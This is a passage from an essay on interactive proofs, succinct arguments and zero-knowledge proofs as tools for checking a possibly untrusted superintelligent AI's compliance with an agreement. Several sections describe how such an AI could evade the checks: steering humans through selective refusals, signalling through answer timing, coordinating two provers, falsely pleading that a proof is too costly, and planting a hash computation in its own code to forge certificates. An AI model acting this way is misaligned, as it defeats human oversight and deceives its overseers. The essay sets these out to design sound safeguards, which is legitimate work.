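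Shamir avoided this by rewriting the formula before the exchange starts. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler technique called degree reduction. Since 0^2 = 0 and 1^2 = 1, replacing x^2 with x leaves the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 unchanged. In the example, 1 − x + x^2 becomes 1 − x + x, which is 1, so the statement holds for both values of x. The verifier checks each reduction with one extra round, in which it again compares polynomials at a random point.

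PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a question about a formula of this kind, so Shamir's protocol covers all of them.

Finding perfect play is such a problem if the length of the game is limited, as it is in Hex, where every move fills a cell of the board. A program can examine the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory, even though the number of lines is astronomical. PSPACE also contains all of NP and the corresponding claims of non-existence. Couillard and colleagues mention that it also includes checking that a system of interacting finite machines never reaches a forbidden state, which matters for the design clause. A controller with 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states, and an interactive proof could in principle establish that no sequence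 of inputs takes it into a dangerous one.

A verifier who questions a single prover cannot settle problems outside PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory could work through every possible conversation between the two and calculate the best chance any prover has of being believed. Perfect play in chess on arbitrarily large boards, with no cap on the number of moves, is probably outside PSPACE because the games can become exponentially long. Problems that require exponential memory are certainly outside it, as are the halting problem and the general question of whether an arbitrary program will ever break a rule.

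### The honest prover's workload

IP = PSPACE guarantees that a prover exists that can convince the verifier of any true claim of this kind, but not that anybody could build one. According to MIT's notes, if a computation uses S units of memory, Shamir's prover needs at least 2^(S log S) steps to prove the result correct. Taken literally, for 100 bits of memory this is about 10^200 steps, whereas the computation itself can take at most about 10^30 before it repeats a state. Even a superintelligence that found better methods than humans could not perform 10^200 operations, so if it had to use this protocol, it would fail to prove many things it knew to be true.

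Couillard and colleagues think interactive proofs are rarely used in practice because the textbook provers enumerate every case, while the programs engineers use to solve logical problems avoid most cases through shortcuts. The ordinary certificates these programs produce can be enormous, and Couillard and colleagues cite proofs that run to petabytes. They therefore built a prover on binary decision diagrams, an existing method that stores a formula as a compact chart by merging identical cases. Producing the proof increases the solving time by only a constant factor. In their experiments, the verifier's running time was negligible and its chance of error was at most 10^-10.

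The method works well only for formulas with compact diagrams. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) notes that no modern program for showing formulas unsatisfiable relies on these diagrams. It presents a protocol for an older procedure based on resolution, a rule that derives new statements from pairs of existing ones. That procedure produces much longer proofs than today's programs.

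In *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026), Czerner, Krauss and colleagues extended the approach to arbitrary resolution proofs and tested it on formulas with up to 250 variables. The original protocol for such claims would essentially require the prover to compute the full truth table, which for 250 variables has about 10^75 rows. Their verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional proof checker, and its advantage grew with formula size. Their provers were about 150 times slower than a standard solver, but a well-equipped AI could handle the extra computation.

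This efficiency depends on using two provers that must not communicate, and the verifier cannot confirm that they don't. Czerner and colleagues, who use this setup, warn that such protocols are unsuitable where security is needed. Their protocol is useful for catching bugs in a solver, but a superintelligence that controlled both provers could coordinate their answers.

### Proofs that cost little more than the computation

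For many ordinary computations, a single prover can be efficient without any such trust. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, considers a weak device that hands a computation to a powerful server and must check the answer. In a *doubly efficient proof*, the honest prover does only moderately more work than the computation itself takes, and the verifier does far less. Earlier protocols could not achieve this even for easy problems, because their honest provers needed more than polynomial time. The soundness guarantee holds even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

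Goldwasser and colleagues describe the computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. The gates sit in layers, and each gate combines two values from the layer below it, down to the input at the bottom. The number of layers is the *depth* of the circuit, and the number of gates is its *size*. The protocol works from the output down:

1. For each layer, there is a polynomial that passes through the values of all its gates. The verifier cannot compute these polynomials, because it would have to run the whole circuit.
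2. The prover states the output, and the verifier turns this into a claim about one point on the output layer's polynomial.
3. That value is a weighted sum over pairs of gates in the layer below. Sum-check reduces the claim about the sum to claims about two points on the lower layer's polynomial.
4. A short further exchange combines the two claims into one, and the parties move down a layer.
5. At the bottom, the verifier computes the required point from the input, which it already has.

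If the prover claims a wrong output, it has to make a false claim about each layer in turn, unless it gets lucky with a challenge. The last false claim is about the input, and the verifier can see that it is false.

The costs depend on the length of the input, n, the circuit's size S and its depth d:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest prover's time | a fixed power of S |
| Verifier's time | n times a fixed power of d and log S |
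| Messages exchanged | d times a fixed power of log S |

The verifier's work depends on the logarithm of the circuit's size S, so if the depth stays the same, multiplying the number of gates by a million adds only about 20 to log S. The basic protocol accepts a false claim with probability at most one half, and 40 repetitions reduce this to below one in a trillion. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler built the first working system from the protocol in 2012.

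The protocol saves the most on computations that are wide and shallow, such as multiplying large matrices, where many operations can happen at once. It saves much less when each step needs the result of the one before, as in a long training run. The verifier must also read the entire input, and it needs a short description of how the circuit's gates connect. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can prepare in advance, but the preparation takes about as long as the computation, and the verifier must not use the prepared data for more than one proof.

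### An AI that can answer only through a verifier

A post on an AI safety forum proposes using interactive proofs to get help from an untrusted AI. Humans would run the AI on a sealed computer and write their question as a formal problem. The AI would talk only to a verifier program, and only the program's verdict would leave the computer. Nobody would read the AI's explanations, so it could not use them to persuade or deceive anyone. It could only confirm an answer that the question already determines, or give no answer.

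People can use a series of yes-or-no answers to get a whole design that meets a formal specification. To leave the AI no choice between acceptable designs, they can ask for the shortest one, and for the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. They then ask whether a design of a given length exists, whether its first bit can be 0, and so on until they have every bit. A design of a million bits takes about a million questions. A "yes" may need only an ordinary certificate, but a "no" requires an interactive proof because it means that no suitable design exists.

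The post leaves open how much work this would require of the AI. Results on how much work a prover must do suggest that the amount varies enormously from problem to problem, and that for some specifications the AI could find the design but not prove the "no" answers along the way. The specification gap also remains.

The author thinks another objection could be fatal to the scheme. An AI that cannot lie to the verifier can still refuse to answer, and the humans cannot tell whether it is unwilling or unable. If they respond to each refusal by trying something else, the AI can steer them towards questions of its choosing, and eventually towards a plan that suits it. Over 100 questions, it can choose among 2^100 patterns of answers and refusals. The AI could also send a message through the timing of its answers. The author's simple remedy is for the program to release every verdict after the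 same fixed delay and treat a late answer as a refusal.

One suggested safeguard against refusals is to run several different AIs and compare which questions they fail to answer. This assumes that the AIs do not coordinate and that humans can judge how hard the questions are. The other suggestion is to decide in advance which question will follow each possible result. The strictest version would end the project at the first refusal. The AI could then choose only when to stop, which leaves 101 possible outcomes for 100 questions instead of 2^100. But the project would also end if an honest AI could not answer a question, and the humans would need a safe plan for every point at which the project might stop.

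Checking compliance with an agreement gives the AI less influence over which claims are checked, because the parties can fix the list at signing. The AI can still conceal a breach by saying that the proof would take too much computation. That excuse is plausible for a proof in Shamir's style, where the honest prover's work may be physically impossible. It is much weaker for a doubly efficient proof, because the parties can estimate how much computation it needs before they sign and make sure the AI has enough computing power. For claims with doubly efficient proofs, the agreement could reasonably treat a missing proof as a violation.

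## Short certificates and what they assume about the prover

Even a doubly efficient proof has two drawbacks for an agreement between an AI and the public. The verifier must read the whole input, which could be a training log of many terabytes, and people who weren't present have to trust that the verifier's coins were random. A *succinct argument*, or SNARK, avoids both drawbacks. It is a short certificate, usually under a megabyte, that anyone can check in a fraction of a second without contacting the prover. But everyone who relies on it has to assume that the prover cannot solve certain mathematical problems.

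### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

A reader who samples three lines of an ordinary proof will probably miss a single mistake. The PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, shows that a prover can write the proof in a format where sampling works. PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". For every problem in NP there is a format with these properties:

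- The rewritten proof is at most polynomially longer than the input.
- The verifier tosses a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, uses them to pick positions, and reads a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is.
- It always accepts a correct proof of a true claim.
- If the claim is false, it rejects any text the prover could write with probability at least one half.

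Twenty repetitions bring the chance of error below one in a million, and the verifier still reads only a fixed number of bits.

The rewriting uses polynomials, as sum-check does. Suppose a program starts with 1 and doubles it twice, so the record of its run is 1, 2, 4. All arithmetic is again modulo 101. The prover finds the polynomial f of degree 2 that has these values at 0, 1 and 2, which is 51x^2 + 51x + 1, and writes down its value at all 101 points. The record is correct if it starts with 1 and f(x+1) − 2f(x) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1. A polynomial that is 0 at both points is a multiple of x(x − 1), so the prover also writes down a table of values for the other factor, q, which is 50 everywhere in this example.

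The verifier picks a random point r, reads three values, and checks that

f(r+1) − 2f(r) = q(r) × r(r − 1)

At r = 10 the values are f(10) = 56, f(11) = 67 and q(10) = 50, and both sides equal 56.

Now suppose the prover claims that the record is 1, 2, 5. The polynomial through these values is x^2 + 1, and whatever constant the prover chooses for q, the equation holds at no more than 2 of the 101 points. Although only one of the three entries is wrong, the verifier would detect the error at at least 99 of the 101 points.

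The verifier must also check that the tables contain polynomials of the right degree. Otherwise, the prover could compute q separately at each point by division, and the false record would fail only at r = 1. The tests read a few more random values, but they can only show that a table is *close* to a polynomial, meaning that it agrees with one at most points. How close a table must be has become a serious question for deployed systems.

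### Fixing the proof before the questions

The PCP theorem applies to a text that already exists when the verifier picks its positions. If the verifier instead asks the prover for the three values, the prover can always answer with three zeros, which satisfy the equation at every r, whatever the record contains.

The prover could send the entire rewritten proof in advance, but this is normally longer than the original certificate. In 1992 Joe Kilian found a way to fix the proof without sending it, using a tree of hashes:

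1. The verifier picks a hash function from a large family and tells the prover which one.
2. The prover writes out the proof and hashes every entry. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left. It sends this value, the *root*.
3. The verifier sends its coin tosses, which determine the positions it wants to read.
4. The prover sends the entries at those positions, along with the neighbouring hashes on each entry's path to the root.
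5. The verifier recomputes the root from each entry and then runs the PCP test.

If the proof has 2^30 entries, about a billion, each opened entry comes with 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or just under a kilobyte. Opening 200 entries takes about 200 kilobytes, while the full proof would fill several gigabytes.

The prover can change an entry after seeing the questions only if it finds a collision, which is a pair of inputs with the same hash. A prover that could find collisions at will could build a tree that opens to whatever values pass the test, and so could certify false claims. Kilian's protocol is therefore only computationally sound, meaning that it relies on the prover lacking the computing power to find collisions.

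Cleverer design hasn't removed this weakness because of a limit that Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad proved in 1998. Roughly, if the prover in a statistically sound proof sends only b bits and the verifier's coins are public, then someone could settle the question without a prover in about 2^b steps. If a prover could convince a verifier that some million-bit certificate exists by sending a thousand bits, anyone could find out whether it exists in about 2^1000 steps, whereas trying every candidate takes 2^1,000,000. Most researchers doubt that such a large saving is possible for NP problems in general. Doubly efficient proofs do not conflict with this result, because they deal with computations that the verifier could carry out itself, given enough time.

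### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

Kilian's protocol still needs a verifier who tosses coins. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed in 1986 how to do without such a verifier in a different kind of protocol, and Silvio Micali applied their method to Kilian's in 1994. The prover hashes the claim together with the root and uses the output, in place of coin tosses, to choose the questions. Any change to the root gives entirely different questions, so the prover should not be able to fit the proof to them. The certificate consists of the root and the opened entries. Anyone can recompute the hash, see which questions the prover had to answer, and check the answers.

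The Fiat–Shamir method solves the problem that Babai and Moran noticed, that a record of an interactive proof convinces only people who trust the coins. But it also lets a lying prover retry in private. In a live exchange, the prover gets one attempt, and the verifier sees it fail. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover can alter an unimportant entry in its false proof, compute the new questions, and repeat until it gets questions it can answer. An error probability of one in a million is good protection in a live exchange, but here the prover needs only about a million attempts to succeed.

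Designers therefore aim for a much smaller error, typically between 2^-80 and 2^-128. According to a report that SoylentNews reposted, all the world's Bitcoin mining hardware would take about 9 billion years to make 2^128 guesses at an encryption key. At the same rate, 2^100 guesses would take about 34 years and 2^80 about 17 minutes. A prover with a thousand times as much hardware would finish 2^100 guesses in about twelve days, so an agreement meant to last fifty years should require an error no larger than 2^-128.

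### The main families

Later designers replaced the original PCPs, which make the prover do far too much work, with proof formats that spread the checks over several rounds. Some also replaced the hash tree with algebraic commitments, whose openings are far shorter.

The most compact of these certificates need a *trusted setup*. Before anyone can make a proof, somebody picks a secret random point, publishes values derived from it, and destroys the secret. The published values let a prover evaluate its polynomials at that point without learning it. The point serves as the verifier's random challenge, but it is chosen beforehand and kept secret rather than sent after the prover has committed to its polynomials. Anyone who learns the point can make the verifier accept false claims, as the sum-check prover could when it knew the first challenge in advance.

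The figures below are approximate and apply to a computation of around a million steps.

| Family | Certificate size | Checking time | Trusted setup | What the prover must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 128 to 192 bytes | 1 to 3 ms | For each program | Solve problems on elliptic curves with pairings |
| PLONK with KZG commitments | 0.4 to 1 KB | A few ms | One for all programs | The same |
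| Bulletproofs | 1 to 2 KB | Seconds, and grows with the computation | None | Compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves |
| STARKs | 50 to 500 KB | 1 to 50 ms | None | Find hash collisions |
| Lattice-based systems | About 50 KB and up | Varies widely | None | Find short vectors in lattices, which are grids in many dimensions |

All of these except Groth16 also depend on the Fiat–Shamir method. Most can hide the evidence as well as shorten it, which matters if the AI or its operators have secrets to protect.

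The table shows that Groth16 is more convenient, so operators often make a STARK first and then a Groth16 proof that the STARK passes its check. The resulting certificate is tiny, but it is only as sound as the elliptic curve. This is a bad trade for checking a superintelligence, because a few hundred kilobytes are easy to send.

### Which assumptions a superintelligence would strain

A trusted setup can fail if someone steals its secret. Organisers guard against this by having many people contribute randomness, which keeps the secret safe if at least one of them destroys their share. More than 140,000 contributions went into the setup that Ethereum, a large blockchain, completed in 2023. To steal that secret, an AI would have had to break into every contributor's machine at the time. But an AI that could compute discrete logarithms could calculate the secret from the published values, however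 many contributors were honest.

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could compute them, and his method would break the first three families in the table. Nobody has built a large enough quantum computer, but AI is already reducing the resources that the known attacks would need. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a paper of 23 November 2026 in which AI-assisted optimisation made a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048, a widely used encryption scheme, more efficient.

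In November 2026 a team that builds infrastructure for Zcash, a private cryptocurrency, urged its users to leave an older part of the system whose proofs rely on pairings, although nobody has shown a practical attack on pairings. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) reports that the team cited a claimed AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis and unsubstantiated rumours about factoring, and that it called such attacks "highly speculative".

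Lattice problems were supposed to be safe from quantum computers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, which an internal Claude model had found, for some of the structured lattice problems behind two American encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic" because, at the smallest sizes in use, it needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than older attacks need. It beats older attacks only on far larger lattices. The group expects improvements soon, and the key question is whether they will reduce the number of operations needed at practical sizes.

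The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while its other papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Structure makes a scheme efficient, but it also gives a good mathematician something to exploit. The certificates in the table are small because they rely on structure.

Anthropic gave its results to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. A prover that wanted to cheat would tell no one about an attack it had found, so the absence of published attacks is weak evidence about what a superintelligence can do.

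Hash functions have the least structure to exploit, which is why some developers are moving towards them. The Block quotes the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake, who wrote that the Anthropic release vindicated plans relying only on hashes. Of the enormous amount of computation the attack needs, he said that "history points to large constants melting". SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature standard, is unaffected by the new attack, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. But hash functions have failed before, even after years of wide use. Researchers produced collisions in MD5 in 2004 and in SHA-1 in 2017. Many proof systems also use newer hash functions such as Poseidon, which have a simple algebraic form to reduce the computation proofs require. For an agreement with a superintelligence, an older function with a messier design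 seems the better choice, even if it makes proofs slower.

Quantum computers threaten hashes much less than they threaten elliptic curves. Grover's algorithm can search N possibilities in about √N steps, but an attacker in a hurry has to split the search among many machines and loses most of the advantage, as cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains in an article on SoylentNews. For a lock with 256 combinations, a single quantum searcher needs 16 tries, while four searchers who split the combinations need 8 tries each, or 32 in total.

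### Weak points in the construction

A false claim can receive a valid certificate even if nobody finds a collision in the hash function. Mathematicians have proved the Fiat–Shamir method sound for a perfectly random function, which everyone can consult but nobody can write down as a program. A real hash function is a program, and in January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this fact in *How to Prove False Statements* to attack a widely used system built on the doubly efficient proof of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum.

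Khovratovich and colleagues design a circuit that contains the hash function itself. The circuit computes the challenge that the hash will produce, then gives an output that differs from the claimed one but whose polynomial agrees with the claimed output's polynomial at exactly that challenge. The verifier compares the two polynomials only there, so it accepts the false claim. This is the same cheat as in sum-check. The attack works for every choice of hash function. Given any program, they can also construct a second program that behaves identically, together with an accepted proof that the second program gives whatever output they choose.

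The attacker has to choose the program, so the danger depends on who writes it. A human-written program that adds up a training log would be hard to exploit. Under the design clause of the specimen agreement, however, the AI supplies the control software and could hide a hash computation among millions of lines of code. The parties can block the practical form of the attack by choosing the hash function after they fix the program. Khovratovich and colleagues describe versions that still work against this defence, but they need extremely deep circuits or further assumptions. Live random questions block all of these versions, because no circuit can compute random choices that have not yet been made.

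Another weak point is the test that a table is close to a polynomial. STARKs save work by combining many tables into one with random weights and testing only the combination. This is safe if a bad table almost always makes the combination bad too. Researchers have proved this up to some distance from the nearest polynomial, but for years many deployed systems relied on a conjecture that it holds almost up to the theoretical maximum.

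The conjecture affects how many questions the verifier needs. If a table is twice as long as necessary to determine its polynomial, a lie survives each question with probability about 0.71 by the proven bound and about 0.5 by the conjecture. Reducing the error to 2^-100 therefore takes 200 questions under the proven bound and 100 under the conjecture. In November 2025 Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, among others, showed that the strongest versions of the conjecture are false. Their counterexamples lie very near the maximum and did not let anyone forge a certificate. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on that blockchain, still asked proof-system teams the following month to reach 128 bits of *provable* security by the end of 2026, with certificates of at most 300 kilobytes. Parties to an agreement with a superintelligence have even less reason to rely on the conjecture, since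 avoiding it only doubles the size of a small file.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula made of clauses with at most three variables each. Trying every assignment to n variables takes about 2^n steps. Under ETH, there is a fixed c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Hundreds of papers assumed ETH to show that other problems are hard.

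OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had disproved the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent still grows almost as fast as n, but its ratio to n falls slowly towards zero, which is enough to refute ETH. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to lead an independent review, but wrote that their participation should not count as certification.

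The Exponential Time Hypothesis is very probably false. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), a blog post two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow notes that Anthropic had released its own proof and that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". By November, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) treated it as false without qualification in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still said that the two companies "claim" a refutation. Public reports up to early December mention no verdict from the review group, so the formal review seems unfinished.

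The result doesn't show that P = NP, and it doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The result also doesn't refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older conjecture from 1990, which implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. Brunner and colleagues show that this hypothesis still implies many of the lower bounds derived from ETH, with a slightly smaller exponent. For the same reason, Goldreich and Håstad's limit on short statistically sound proofs becomes only slightly weaker.

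The new algorithms also don't help at any size that could occur in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before they beat the best existing methods. Even after his improvements to Anthropic's algorithm, his estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, while the observable universe has around 2^266 atoms. He also argues that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can give any advantage below about 2^6000 variables. Majdoddin wrote this preprint with Claude models and computed his thresholds from only the main term of the running time, but the margin is so large that substantial errors would not change the conclusion.

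None of the certificates in the table rests on ETH. A forger could write the search for a hash collision as a 3-SAT formula, but for a standard function such as SHA-256 the formula would have tens of thousands of variables. With 50,000 variables, even an algorithm that needed only 2^(n/100) steps would take 2^500, while a simple collision search on a 256-bit hash takes about 2^128. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a weaker hardness assumption does not necessarily mean a broken system. Conversely, a proof of ETH would not guarantee that any hash function is safe, because ETH concerns the hardest formulas, and those that describe a particular hash may be easy.

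The refutation of ETH has nevertheless affected cryptography in one place. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's result and run in slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers. More importantly, the refutation shows that an AI can disprove an assumption specialists have relied on for decades. The belief that nobody can find collisions in a hash function is the same kind of assumption, supported mainly by people's failure to find them so far. A superintelligence that found a fast algorithm for all of NP could forge every certificate in the table, but its chance of passing 20 rounds of the graph protocol with a false claim would still be 2^-20.

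### Choosing between them

The parties should first consider whether they need any of this machinery. If the verifier can afford to read an ordinary certificate in full, as it can with a formal proof of a few million lines, it should do that and make no assumption about the prover. For anything longer, the options differ in what the prover would need in order to cheat:

| Option | What a lying prover needs | Who else can check the result | Main cost |
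|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically sound interactive proof | Luck, or advance knowledge of the coins | People who trust the coins | The verifier reads the whole input and goes through many rounds |
| Hash tree with live questions | Luck, or hash collisions | People who trust the coins | A verifier must be present for each check |
| Published hash-based certificate | Hash collisions, a flaw in the Fiat–Shamir step, or enough retries | Everyone | More assumptions |

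Statistical soundness is worth the extra work when a mistake would be irreversible, for example when humans are about to give the AI control that they cannot take back. It is practical if the verifier has the data and the computation is wide and shallow. It is not available for a short proof that a huge hidden record exists.

A published certificate is adequate for frequent reports where the parties can still react if they discover a forgery later. It also holds up better than encryption when the underlying cryptography is later broken. An eavesdropper can store secret messages and read them once somebody breaks the cipher, but a certificate that people checked and archived in 2027 keeps its value even if hash collisions become easy to find in 2035, because the AI would have had to find them in 2027. Certificates that arrive after collisions become easy to find are worthless. The review group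 recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, which the parties could do here by requiring two certificates for every important claim, one based on hashes and one on unstructured lattices.

Between these extremes, a hash tree with live questions is much safer and only slightly less convenient. The prover can't test false proofs in advance because it doesn't know the questions. If each false claim has a 2^-40 chance of passing and the prover makes one every day for fifty years, its chance of ever succeeding is about one in 60 million. With a published certificate and the same error, the prover can try in private until a false proof passes. That takes about a trillion attempts, which a single graphics card could make within an hour or so. A live verifier can also pick a fresh hash function at the start of each session and demand the root soon afterwards, so a collision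 the prover spent years computing for another function is useless.

A fresh hash function does not protect data that the AI committed to long ago, such as the registered model, whose hash is in the identity clause. That commitment has to hold for as long as anyone relies on it. The parties would need to keep the original file and rehash it with a newer function while they still trust the old one, because once the old one is broken, nobody could tell the registered model from a substitute with the same hash.

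## Zero-knowledge proofs of compliance

An AI could settle many questions about compliance by handing over its evidence, but it may have good reasons to refuse. Anyone who receives a model's weights can copy the model or search it for weaknesses. Governments have a similar problem with military secrets. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, note that states resist declaring sensitive sites during disarmament talks because they fear revealing militarily useful information too early. An agreement with all of humanity makes this harder, because letting everyone check the evidence also gives it to people who might misuse it.

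Some designs are dangerous to publish. In March 2026, a team led by Google's quantum computing group announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin using fewer computing resources than earlier methods. The team gave the size of its circuits in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) but withheld the circuits themselves. Instead, it published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

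### What the verifier could have produced alone

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero knowledge in the same 1985 paper as interactive proofs. Under their definition, the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim if it could have written the whole conversation itself.

In the definition Goldreich and colleagues use, a proof system is zero-knowledge if every polynomial-time verifier has a matching *simulator*, a polynomial-time program that never contacts the prover. For every true claim, the simulator produces conversations that no efficient test can tell apart from real ones. Running the simulator therefore lets the verifier work out anything it could have worked out after talking to the prover.

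The definition of zero knowledge covers verifiers that break the rules, so the protocol for two non-isomorphic graphs, A and B, probably doesn't meet it. A verifier could send the prover some third graph and learn from the answer whether it matches A or B, which the verifier might be unable to find out alone. Goldreich and colleagues repair the protocol by making the verifier first show that it knows how to get its graph from A or B.

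### Three colours and locked boxes

Goldreich and colleagues' best-known protocol concerns colouring. The prover claims that it can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that every line joins two different colours. It wants to convince the verifier without revealing the colouring. Each round runs as follows:

1. The prover swaps the three colours around at random, for example turning all red points green, all green points blue and all blue points red.
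2. It puts the colour of each point in a separate locked box and sends all the boxes to the verifier. In the digital version, a commitment replaces each box.
3. The verifier picks one line at random.
4. The prover sends the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that line. The verifier rejects unless they contain two different colours.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one line will fail the test however the prover fills the boxes. In a graph with 1,000 lines, the verifier may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a failing line in a given round. But the prover has to pass every round, and the chance of passing 27,700 rounds with a false claim is about 2^-40, or about one in a trillion.

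The random swap keeps the colouring secret because each round shows the verifier only two different colours picked at random, unrelated to the colours in any other round. Without the swap, the verifier could open a different line each round and gradually assemble the whole colouring.

The simulator can produce such rounds without knowing a colouring. It guesses which line the verifier will pick, puts two different random colours in those boxes, and fills the rest with dummy values. If the verifier picks another line, the simulator resets the verifier to its state before the round and tries again. This takes about 1,000 attempts per round, or 28 million in all, which is easy for a computer. A real prover can't cheat this way because it can't reset the verifier.

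Resetting a quantum computer is harder because reading its output disturbs its state. *Zero Knowledge Proofs in Quantum Networks* (2026) credits John Watrous with showing in 2006 that the colouring protocol stays zero-knowledge even if the verifier has a quantum computer.

### From colourings to every claim in NP

The protocol covers every claim in NP because any such claim can become a question about colouring. A program that checks a certificate can be written as a logical formula, and the formula as a graph:

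- Three points joined in a triangle must all have different colours. Call these colours "true", "false" and "neutral".
- Each variable becomes two points, one for the variable and one for its negation. Lines join them to each other and to the neutral point, so one must be "true" and the other "false".
- Each clause of the formula becomes a few extra points, with lines placed so that a valid colouring exists only if at least one part of the clause is "true".

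The graph then has a valid colouring exactly when some certificate passes the check. The same translation turns a certificate into a colouring, so a prover that already has its evidence needs no extraordinary computing power. Michael Ben-Or and others later extended the result to every claim that has an interactive proof, again assuming that secure encryption exists. These include claims of absence, such as that a controller never reaches a forbidden state.

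A graph that represents a real training log could have many billions of lines, and the number of rounds grows in proportion. The succinct arguments used in practice hide the evidence more efficiently. In the earlier example, the prover encoded the record 1, 2, 4 as a polynomial f with these values at 0, 1 and 2. It can add the polynomial (a + bx) × x(x − 1)(x − 2) to f, with a and b chosen at random. The addition is zero at 0, 1 and 2, so it leaves the record unchanged, but it makes any two other values of f completely random. If the verifier draws its point r from 3 to 99, it reads two random numbers, f(r) and f(r+1), and a third, q(r), that it could have calculated from them, so a simulator can produce all three. The tests that check whether the tables are close to polynomials read more values, so the prover has to add more randomness to hide those too.

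### The trade-off between secrecy and soundness

A commitment has to keep its contents secret and prevent the prover from changing them, but it can't do both against opponents with unlimited computing power. If a sealed value gives no information at all about whether it contains red or green, there must be a way to open it as either, and a powerful enough prover could find both ways.

Goldreich and colleagues use commitments that can be opened in only one way. In Moni Naor's simple method for making them, the verifier sends a random 384-bit string. To commit to a 0, the prover picks a secret 128-bit seed, stretches it to 384 bits with a public program, and sends the result. To commit to a 1, it does the same but flips the bits wherever the verifier's string has a 1. To open a commitment both ways, the prover needs two seeds whose stretched versions differ by exactly the verifier's string.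 There are at most 2^256 pairs of seeds and 2^384 possible strings, so the chance that such a pair exists is at most 2^-128. Soundness is therefore statistical, but secrecy lasts only as long as nobody can tell the stretched seeds from random strings.

Other protocols, which are arguments, make the opposite choice, so that even unlimited computing power would not reveal the secret.

Any protocol is unlikely to provide both statistical soundness and statistical secrecy for all of NP. Lance Fortnow proved in *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* (1987) that if a type of claim has a proof with both properties, then the opposite claim has an interactive proof with only a few messages. His method runs the simulator on a false claim. If the simulator produces nonsense, or a conversation that the verifier would reject, this shows that the claim is false. If it produces a convincing conversation,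 its output must differ greatly from any real exchange, because the verifier would nearly always reject in a real one. A strong prover can demonstrate the difference by predicting the coin tosses in the simulated conversation.

Fortnow's method turns the zero-knowledge proof of graph isomorphism into the protocol with the secret coin. In the proof that A and B are isomorphic, the prover sends a scrambled graph H, and the verifier chooses A or B and asks the prover to show how H comes from that graph. The simulator picks A or B first and scrambles it to make H. When the graphs are not isomorphic, a strong prover can tell from H which one the simulator picked, so that pick serves as the secret coin.

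His result, applied to three-colouring, would give short interactive proofs that a graph has *no* valid colouring. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos had shown that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of problems of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...". Each step up the ladder allows one more switch between "for every" and "there is", and most researchers believe that each step adds harder problems. If the hierarchy collapsed, problems above the second step would be no harder than those on it. Fortnow points out that the theorem does not apply to arguments.

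For most claims, then, either soundness or secrecy has to rest on a hardness assumption, and the better choice depends on who is proving what to whom:

| | The AI proves something to humans | Humans prove something to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical soundness, computational secrecy | The AI cannot pass off a false claim; humans might one day uncover its secret | Humans cannot pass off a false claim; the AI might uncover their secret |
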